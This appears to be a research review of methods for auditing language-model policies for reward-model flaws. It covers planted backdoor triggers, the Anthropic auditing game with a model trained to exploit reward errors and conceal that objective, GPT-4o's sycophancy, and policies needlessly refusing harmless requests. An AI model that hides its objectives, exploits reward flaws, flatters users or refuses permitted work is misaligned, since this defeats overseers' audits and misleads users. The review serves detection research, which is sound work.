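The penalties helped the policy. On a counseling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the policy trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39, while the policy trained with Dynalize ended at 3.84. GLM 5.2 judged this benchmark too, but two other language models that rated the same conversations also scored the Dynalize policy higher.

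The quality of the search is harder to judge because there is no complete list of the naturally occurring flaws to show which ones GLM 5.2 missed. GLM 5.2 also saw the reward scores, which an outsider would not have. Even with the scores, the evidence against the reward model is only correlational, because a habit common in high-scoring answers may merely accompany quality, as the word "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

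Baldo and colleagues then used the list to try to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred answer had a high score and none of the habits, and the rejected answer had at least one. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons, which was 78.6%, up from 78.5%. A new policy exploited the retrained model as well. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while its reward score kept climbing, and GLM 5.2 listed mostly different habits this time. The retraining apparently suppressed many of the old habits. That doesn't prove the original scores had promoted them, since training on the new comparisons would have made the reward model penalize even a habit it had previously ignored.

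An outsider could attempt a similar search without scores by giving a language model answers from the policy and the reference policy and asking how they differ. This would find habits that became more common during training, whatever caused them. It would not find a flaw that the policy has not yet exploited, a limit that Baldo and colleagues also acknowledge in their own method.

### Questioning the policy

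An auditor who converses with a policy can choose the prompts and ask it to explain its behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an auditor can learn this way. At the AI company Anthropic, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about it tried to work out what was wrong.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic papers, memos and blog posts that presented these errors as fact. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. The finished model also exploited the other five more often, though neither the examples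 nor the reward had encouraged this. It sometimes exploited a new error described only in the prompt. Versions trained without the synthetic documents did all this much less. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to do whatever it believes reward models score highly.

No real reward model had these errors, though the simulated reward favored 47 of them. On the other five, the model was seeking reward based on what it had read.

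The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective. They asked the teams to explore freely at first and planned to show them one odd habit later. The habit, one of the five held-out errors, was ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the errors. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million texts, about 450 of which described the invented errors. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only talk to the model through an API.

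| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviors, then internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Data, and in practice only conversation with the model | Leading prompts, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | None found | More than 14 | More than 70 |

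Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. An auditor can look up the training texts on which a given feature is most active. One researcher on Team 1 found the answer in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors and examining the features that became active. One of them led to the synthetic documents. Marks and colleagues later found that neither the autoencoder nor the model was necessary for this success. When they searched the training texts for passages close in meaning to the same sentence, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th.

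Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, phrased as private notes, and let the model continue. The team noticed mentions of reward models and of an invented Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. Searching for either keyword would have led directly to the documents, but the team first found them by searching for a fictional person's name that recurred in the data.

Some of the model's habits misled the teams. For example, it often inserted irrelevant facts such as atomic numbers, because it had been trained on descriptions of reward models that score such facts highly. Some teams searched these numbers for coded messages.

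Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never explained them. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each behavior. Marks and colleagues think conversation alone could have been enough, because the model describes the errors in detail when asked about the Oxford study. Only one team tried this, so its failure is weak evidence about what is possible, but it shows that more than 70 hours of skilled questioning can fail to find the cause.

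The success of the other three teams is limited evidence about flawed reward models, because all three found documents that stated the errors in plain words. A real reward model that favors Norvane doesn't come with documents describing that bias, and a policy that learned the habit from scores may be unable to describe the rule behind it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have made the game too easy for teams with data access, and that concealment training may be unrealistic.

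In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. After they trained the model to resist questioning, an automated interrogator almost never obtained an admission, even when the interrogator had been given the secret.

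Two indirect methods also failed on the replication. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a third-person text about the assistant. On Anthropic's model, Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the errors in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second.

Concealment training changed how the replication model explained its behavior, but the model kept exploiting the reward model's errors about as often as before. An auditor who counts how many recipes contain chocolate will still find the habit, but must first think to check for chocolate.

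Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the replication with a public sparse autoencoder that wasn't trained on it. They found a feature that activated when the model exploited various errors, such as by recommending a film or inserting a country's population. The feature also activated on the synthetic documents, but it responded to ordinary text about chemistry and technology too. They did not run an auditing game, so it's unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

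### Searching for a trigger

Ordinary questions are unlikely to expose a flaw triggered by an arbitrary string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find such strings. The organizers used Rando and Tramèr's method to train five LLaMA-2 policies, each with its own secret trigger. They poisoned 25% of the labels, five times the smallest share that had passed the flaw on to the policy in the earlier experiments.

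Contestants received the five policies and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each policy, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that could be added to any question to make the policy's answers as harmful as possible. The organizers scored the entries on 2,300 private questions.

The organizers added up the average safety scores for the five policies, so a lower total means more harmful answers. The last column below shows how much of the planted triggers' effect each entry reproduced.

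| Strings added to the questions | Total safety score | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Median of the 12 entries | −14.5 | 53% |

Five of the 12 entries reproduced less than a quarter of the effect. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character. For one policy, the winning team found a string that made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did but shared no tokens with it. An auditor who finds a string that causes the bad behavior has therefore not necessarily found the planted condition, because the string may work through some other weakness in the policy.

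The contestants had much more information than most auditors would. They knew that every policy had a trigger and roughly how long it was. A month before the deadline, the organizers added that none of the triggers contained spaces and that some were readable English. The two best teams also narrowed their searches by comparing the five policies with one another. Rando and colleagues note that auditors are unlikely to have such closely related models in practice. Because the contest included no clean policy, it couldn't measure how often these searches would report a trigger that doesn't exist.

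Perhaps most importantly, contestants knew what the triggers did and had a reward model that could measure the effect. Someone looking for the rule that favors Norvane when a prompt says "this weekend" would not know to score brand recommendations.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the behavior in advance. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The poisoned models in that test gave one fixed output when triggered. A policy trained against a reward model with a triggered flaw would usually give varied answers, which may be harder to detect.

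For two backdoored models released by other researchers, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts that resembled the trigger without setting it off. The prompts for one model shared the theme of role-play in archaic language, which was close to the real trigger. An auditor would see nothing wrong in the model's answers to these prompts, but could use the theme to guide a further search.

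Half of the 40 test answers in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) came from prompts that contained the known trigger, so the paper tests whether a monitor can recognize triggered answers, not whether it can find an unknown trigger.

Searching the policy can't reveal a trigger that only the reward model responds to. A search of the policies from Rando and Tramèr's main experiment could easily have found nothing in the cases where they poisoned less than 5% of the labels.

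### Comparing the policy with the reference policy

Reading and questioning both depend on which answers the policy happens to write. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead compare the scores that two models give to possible next words. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, the method computes

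$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{policy}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit that each model gives to $v$. A positive difference means that training raised the token's score.

Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of these roughly 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then outputs the 100 tokens that appear on the most lists. The auditor doesn't have to guess what the policy has learned or ask it anything, but does need logits from both models, which must share a vocabulary.

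This comparison can detect changes far too small to show up in a sample of answers. If the probability of "Norvane" at some position rises a thousandfold but remains tiny, its log still rises by 6.9, which could put the word near the top of the list for that position. Estimating the reward itself from such differences requires further assumptions.

Kocher and colleagues applied the method to Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, not to Anthropic's own model. The output contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 invented errors.

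| Tokens found | Matching error |
|---|---|
| "chocolate" | Recipes score higher if they contain chocolate |
| "atomic", "aluminum", "copper" | Answers that mention a chemical element score higher if they give its atomic number |
| "decimal" | Numbers score higher with at least one decimal place |
| "Kotlin" | Code in the Kotlin language scores lower if it uses nullable types |
| "Hindi" | Answers in Hindi score lower if they use English loanwords |

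The choice of texts affected which errors the search revealed. Spanish or multilingual texts produced color words, which match a held-out error about answers in Spanish. Math problems produced tokens related to an error about writing probabilities as odds. A flaw that acts only on Spanish prompts is in effect triggered by the language, so an auditor who used only English texts could miss it.

The tokens usually reveal a subject rather than a scoring rule. Kocher and colleagues matched them against the list of errors, which a real auditor wouldn't have. "Chocolate" is a strong clue on its own, but an auditor who saw "Hindi" would have to ask the policy many questions in Hindi to discover a penalty on English loanwords. An auditor can use the output to choose what to ask about. This would probably have helped Team 4, but that team had no access to the logits.

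The result may also overstate how well the method would work on a policy that learned only from a flawed reward model. The replication's training included synthetic documents with thousands of words about chocolate, Kotlin and atomic numbers, and that alone could have raised the logits for related tokens. The highest-ranked token was "AI", the general subject of those documents.

In another experiment, Kocher and colleagues showed that the method can directly pick up the wording of training texts. They used a variant of the method that sorts tokens into groups, and tested it on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on false facts about baking and Python comments. One group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on its own answers and their scores, not on documents about the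 scoring rule, so the signs of a flaw could be considerably fainter. They might also be hard to interpret if the flaw concerned length or a confident tone, which no short list of words captures.

### Tracing a habit inside the company

Developers can combine these searches with records that outsiders don't have. OpenAI has published two accounts of doing this for released models, both involving flaws that had not been planted.

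On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from a comparison policy trained without the new signal. The attribution therefore rests mainly on knowing what had changed and that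 users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before the release had not stopped it. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings among its measures in such trials, so this one may have partly measured what the new signal rewarded, and a policy that had learned to please its raters would be expected to do well.

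Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but couldn't name the problem, and OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. Auditing each new reward signal separately might not have prevented the release either, since every change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

The search for why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins took longer and produced more direct evidence. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Both had become more common, but the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

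After GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase in the use of the words. Usage data suggested a connection to the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs, and the comparison linked the words to the reward for the Nerdy style. This comparison resembles a matched-pairs test, although the outputs could also differ in other ways.

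Knowing what to look for made further searching easier, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

An outsider with access to ChatGPT could have compared how often each personality used the word "goblin" and found it far more often in Nerdy answers. But the Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained the difference without any flaw in the reward. OpenAI needed the reward scores to show that a reward signal favored the word.

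## Reconstructing the reward from the policy

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward signal because it still had the scores. An auditor who has only the policy and the reference policy can try to infer the scores. The formula for the optimal policy turns rewards into probabilities, so someone who knows the probabilities can invert it. But real training seldom reaches the optimum. Researchers have also judged most reconstructions by how well they match the true reward overall, and a good overall match is weak evidence that a reconstruction would reveal a rare flaw.

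### Solving the training objective for the reward

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of an answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The log ratio is the implicit reward, which DPO multiplies by $\beta$ before using it as a score. It is zero if training left the answer as likely as before and positive if training made it likelier. The last term is unknown in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the reference policy could give. But it doesn't depend on $y$, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt:

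$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference policy has only two answers to a question about kettles. One names Norvane and is given 10% of the time, and the other is given 90% of the time. The two would score the same without a half-point bonus for naming the brand. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the Norvane answer 94% of the time. The implicit reward is then 2.24 for that answer and −2.76 for the other, or 0.22 and −0.28 after multiplying by $\beta$. The difference between these last two values is exactly the half-point bonus, although neither value equals the bonus on its own.

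The cancellation works only between answers to the same prompt. If the reference policy had named Norvane half of the time, the same bonus would have given the Norvane answer an implicit reward of 0.69 instead of 2.24. To detect a trigger such as "this weekend", an auditor therefore has to compute the gap in implicit reward between an answer that names the brand and one that doesn't, both with and without the phrase in the prompt, and compare the two gaps. The auditor can't detect the trigger by checking only whether one answer's implicit reward rises when the prompt contains the phrase.

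The auditor can't recover the prompt-dependent term, but this doesn't matter because the term doesn't affect the policy. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can't recover the reward's scale either.

A larger problem is that the formula returns a reward for any pair of models, even if no reward model was involved. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that any model fine-tuned from a reference model has an implicit reward. If the auditor compares a released assistant with its base model, the result mixes the reward model's influence with that of every other training stage in between.

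Even when reinforcement learning is the only stage, the formula recovers the reward for which the policy would be optimal, not the one the developer used. Hahm and colleagues' clean policies had changed so little that the increase in their use of the keyword implied a bonus hundreds of times smaller than the likely one. If the policy never sampled a rewarded attribute during training, the bonus had no direct effect on the policy, and no method can recover it from the policy.

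### Preferences over answers the policy never writes

An auditor with access to both models' weights can compute the implicit reward of any text, including a matched pair that neither model would write. The auditor can therefore find a preference that has no visible effect on the policy's answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that such hidden preferences can exist. An implicit reward, scaled by $\beta$, can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training multiplies the policy's chance of giving a correct answer by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 148. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a billion tries, the trained policy could rank all answers perfectly and still give a correct one about once in 7 million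 tries.

They also demonstrated this on a hard puzzle: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, directly on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. Yet the trained model never produced a valid route when asked for one.

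But the implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer replies that agreed with a list of statements over replies that disagreed, using four handwritten replies of each kind. They then paraphrased the replies. Ordinary reward models still ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards had learned the opposite preference for the new wording.

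This can happen because next-token probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a policy began 20% of its answers with "Certainly" before training and 60% after. If the other openings shrank in proportion, "Sure" is now half as likely as before, so its implicit reward is −0.69. An auditor would infer a penalty on "Sure", although the reward model may reward both words equally. This error would disappear at the true optimum, where equally rewarded answers gain probability by the same factor. Razin and colleagues analyze the individual updates that move a model toward a solution, and a policy whose training stops early may keep the error.

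In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit ones on test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But on math and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit rewards did about as well as the ordinary ones or better.

All of these models learned from fixed comparisons, as DPO does. Policies trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently, since they learn from their own answers. Still, auditors usually make matched pairs by having another language model rewrite an answer, which introduces the kind of unfamiliar wording on which implicit rewards fail. Changing as few words as possible in an answer the policy wrote is probably safer. Length also matters, because an answer's implicit reward adds up over its tokens.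 If training made each token of a 200-token answer 1% more likely for some unrelated reason, the implicit reward would rise by about 2.

Hahm and colleagues' DPO result shows that the approach can work for a simple flaw, because the implicit reward favored "AI" on matched pairs nearly as often as the separate reward model did.

### Checking a suspected trigger

Xie and colleagues turned the comparison of two answers into a test for triggered flaws. They define the reward gap, or ReGap, as the implicit reward of a harmless answer $y^+$ minus that of a harmful answer $y^-$ to the same prompt:

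$$\Delta(x,y^+,y^-) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

A negative gap means training favored the harmful answer over the harmless one. Only the sign matters, so the auditor doesn't need to know $\beta$.

Xie and colleagues tried this on the five poisoned policies that Rando and colleagues made for their trigger-finding contest, with Llama-2-7B as the reference policy. For each test prompt, they had the policy write a harmless answer to the plain prompt and a harmful answer to the prompt with the secret trigger. They then added different strings to the end of the prompt and computed the gap between the two answers with each string. The misspecification rate is the share of prompts on which the gap is negative.

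| String added to the prompt | Misspecification rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 20% |
| Another policy's trigger (average) | About 40% |
| The policy's own trigger | Nearly 99% |

The own-trigger rate is less impressive than it looks, because Xie and colleagues used the true trigger both to obtain the harmful answer and in the test prompt. The policy wrote that answer in response to that exact prompt, so its implicit reward there is almost certain to be high. The test can confirm a suspicion about a particular string, but it doesn't find an unknown trigger.

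An auditor with a list of suspicious strings would also have trouble deciding what counts as a match. The rates for wrong triggers were twice the rate for plain prompts, and at least one policy had a rate above 50% with a wrong trigger. All five policies had working triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how high the rate would be for a clean policy. For a flaw that isn't about harm, such as the bonus for Norvane when a prompt says "this weekend", the auditor would have to guess which pair of answers to compare.

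### Learning a reward from examples of behavior

Another approach is to train a new model whose scores for answers explain how the policy differs from the reference policy. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior and has a longer history in robotics.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to apply it to language models trained with RLHF. They used PPO to make the text of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew the true reward they were trying to recover. To recover it, they froze a base model and trained a single linear layer on its internal representations to score non-toxic texts above toxic ones. The non-toxic texts stood for the trained policy's behavior, and the toxic texts stood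 for the earlier model's behavior.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on Jigsaw, a public dataset of online comments labeled by toxicity. The reward recovered with the 70-million-parameter model classified 84.15% of comments correctly, and the one from the larger model 88.52%, although their abstract gives a figure of up to 85%. In their error analysis, the reward from the smaller model correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only half of the toxic ones. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 75%, lower than the reported 84.15%.

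These scores measure agreement with the toxicity labels, not with the reward. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier used to train the policies. That improvement would be welcome in a toxicity filter, but it would be a failure in an audit, because a reconstruction that corrects the original's mistakes hides the flaws the auditor is looking for.

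By contrasting toxic with non-toxic texts, Joselowitz and colleagues also ensured that any reward they recovered would concern toxicity. An auditor who didn't know what the training had rewarded could not have sorted the texts this way.

The experiment did show that quite different rewards can fit the same data. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Of eight versions that classified comments about equally well, some gave toxic comments strongly negative scores, while others mainly gave non-toxic comments high scores. They regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know how many points a particular attribute earned.

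When the original RLHF run had barely changed the policy, the reward recovered with the smaller model did no better than chance, at 50%. This limit applies to any reconstruction from behavior, because behavior that training didn't change provides no evidence about the reward.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, estimated a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. It assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, and that the trained policy's answer to a prompt is usually preferred to the reference policy's, following the Bradley-Terry formula. It updated the distribution over the weights in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers. A wide distribution means that many different rewards would explain the policy equally well.

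The distribution narrowed with every round, partly because new comparisons normally make the estimate more certain under these assumptions, even if no weighted sum of the features describes the true reward well. In a separate test on helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained policy's answer above the reference policy's in about 73% of pairs, and the result differed little between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

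Bou and colleagues also trained new policies against the recovered toxicity reward. The policy trained on the first-round reward wrote repetitive, off-topic text that broke off abruptly. This text avoided toxic words but was useless. Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote normal text, as did the policy trained on the original classifier, so the first-round reward had a flaw that the original lacked. Auditors who find something odd in a reconstructed reward therefore have to check that the reconstruction didn't introduce it.

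To test for misleading shortcuts, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the recovered reward's scores for the resulting answers became more uncertain. This added uncertainty is a helpful warning about unfamiliar inputs. But they didn't add a bonus for the keywords to the original reward, so the test doesn't show that the method would recover one.

### From a reconstructed score to a list of features

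*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a reconstruction of this kind with a way to name what the reconstructed reward favors. The method needs only sampled answers from the policy and the reference policy, with no access to weights or probabilities.

They begin by building small lineups. For each prompt, they draw one answer from the policy, $y_0$, and $K$ answers from the reference policy, $y_1$ to $y_K$. A new network $R$ scores all of them, and training adjusts it to give the policy's answer the highest score by minimizing

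$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{R(x,y_0)}}{e^{R(x,y_0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

With $K = 4$, their usual choice, a network that scores all five answers equally gives the policy's answer a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.61. If it scores the policy's answer two points above each of the others, the probability rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.43.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given answer in the lineup came from the policy is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The contrastive loss is lowest when $e^{R}$ is proportional to the same ratio, so the ideal $R$ is the implicit reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the policy is optimal, this $R$ equals the true reward divided by $\beta$, again up to such a constant. Beigi and colleagues prove that no other ambiguity remains.

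The proof assumes unlimited samples, so rare attributes can be missed in practice. For example, if a half-point bonus raises an attribute's frequency from one in a million to 0.015%, it would appear in about seven of 50,000 answers from the policy, the sample size Beigi and colleagues typically used. A network could easily treat those seven as noise. An auditor who has both sets of weights and thinks to test the attribute would have a better chance, since the implicit reward shows the 148-fold increase in a single matched pair.

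Once they have the reconstructed score, Beigi and colleagues break it into parts with a sparse autoencoder. The Anthropic teams used such a tool on the policy itself, but here it describes the internal activity of the scoring network just before its last layer. The last layer is linear, so the score becomes a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active in an answer, and $\omega_i$ is the number of points the feature earns per unit of activity. Only a few features are active in each answer, so the auditor gets a short list of how many points each one contributed. If the autoencoder has learned a feature for Norvane, the list shows how much the brand contributed.

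A feature can earn many points for good reasons, so the scorecard alone doesn't reveal a flaw. Beigi and colleagues therefore collect answers that are known to exploit the reward and calculate each feature's average contribution to their scores, $\bar H_i$. They compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the feature's contribution to answers in general:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

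The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The method flags a feature if its average contribution is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2. For example, if a Norvane feature normally contributes 0.01 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, but averages 0.30 points in the exploiting answers, its index is 2.9 and the method flags it. GPT-4o then reads the passages that most activate each flagged feature and describes what they have in common.

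### How well the reconstruction matched

Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction alone. They trained Llama-2-7B against five known reward models in turn, reconstructed each reward, and compared it with the original. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the answers, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap of the top 10% |
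|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

In their introduction, Beigi and colleagues claim a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five, but their results reach that figure for only one. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were close to the originals. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers in 45.8 to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

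They then tested whether the flagged features could pick out individual answers that exploit a reward in three settings. In the first, which was synthetic, the policy exploited an imperfect stand-in for a known reward. The second had a bias toward long answers, and the third had a bias toward refusing harmless requests. The AUROC below is the probability that a randomly chosen exploiting answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

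| Setting | Flagged features | Original reward score | Simple rule for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The flagged features did best in every setting, though a simple rule already scored 0.79 for long answers. The feature descriptions also make sense. For long answers, the 22 flagged features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unneeded caveats and padded lists. For needless refusals, 19 features covered stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

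Beigi and colleagues trained the policy further with a penalty on the flagged features added to the reward. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, which is further evidence that the features matter.

However, Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the exploit, and they acknowledge that collecting these requires some idea of what the exploit looks like. An auditor who has 100 answers labeled as improper promotions of Norvane has already noticed the problem. The features could still help the auditor identify the rule the reward follows, for instance by showing whether it favors this brand or any confident recommendation.

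### How much a high correlation proves

Suppose a reward consists of an ordinary part and a planted rule, and that a reconstruction copies the ordinary part perfectly but misses the rule altogether. The rule adds $b$ standard deviations of the ordinary part to a share $q$ of the answers, regardless of how good they are. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the reconstruction and the true reward is then

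$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 q(1-q)}}$$

If the rule adds three standard deviations to one answer in 1,000, the correlation is about 0.996. The Spearman correlation would be about 0.998 if the ordinary scores follow a bell curve. Beigi and colleagues argue that the overlap between the top-scoring answers matters most, since policies exploit a reward at the high end. But about 99% of the answers in the top tenth would still be the same under both scores.

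A rule this rare could still dominate a policy. With a standard deviation of one point and $\beta = 0.1$, the three-point bonus adds 30 to the log-odds of the attribute, which raises its frequency from 0.1% of answers to almost 100% under the optimal policy. The reconstruction would look nearly perfect but miss this rule, the most important fact about the reward.

Beigi and colleagues' Pearson correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91, low enough that their reconstructions could have missed much more common flaws. A reconstruction with no other errors would still reach 0.91 if it missed a rule that shifted the reward by three standard deviations on 2.4% of answers. Their reconstructions probably have many small errors instead, but one large error could produce the same correlation.

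The result also depends on which answers the auditor uses. If 60% of the answers had the rewarded attribute, missing the same rule would lower the correlation to 0.56. Answers from a policy that exploits the flaw are therefore a much better test than a fixed audit set in which the attribute is rare, but they don't help with a flaw the policy hasn't learned to exploit.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, propose concentrating the training of such reconstructions on pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which might make the reconstructions more sensitive. They report that the resulting rewards reflect what the policies learned better than standard ones do. If a planted rule makes a worse answer win, a reconstruction that has learned only about quality will rank that pair wrongly, so this method would train on it more. This can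 only help if the sample contains such pairs, and the method would also train more on mistakes caused by chance.

Matched pairs test a reconstructed reward more directly than any correlation. After planting a bonus $b$ and training a policy, a researcher could use the reconstructed reward to score pairs of answers that differ only in the rewarded attribute. If the policy came close to the optimum, a good reconstruction would score the two answers about $b/\beta$ apart. Joselowitz and colleagues did something similar for toxicity. When they deleted an insult from one comment, the original classifier's score rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The reward recovered with the larger model rose from −8.74 to −2.27, but the one recovered with the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. One comment is weak evidence, but it shows how a reward with respectable overall accuracy can fail to respond to the feature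 it is supposed to measure.

### Which planted flaws researchers have recovered

So far, only researchers who already knew what to look for have found planted flaws by reconstructing the reward. Hahm et al. knew their keyword when they scored matched pairs with DPO's implicit reward, and Xie et al. had all five triggers. Joselowitz et al. and Bou et al. recovered the intended training goal, toxicity or helpfulness, and planted no error in it. Beigi et al. examined verbosity and needless refusals, which were well-known flaws that the labeled examples indicated.

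This makes it likely that a reconstruction can confirm a constant bias that training has strongly amplified, and somewhat likely that it can help describe one. There is almost no evidence that it can do either for a triggered flaw whose trigger is unknown. The sampled prompts would have to contain the trigger, and the auditor would have to compare prompts with and without it, which requires some idea of what to compare.

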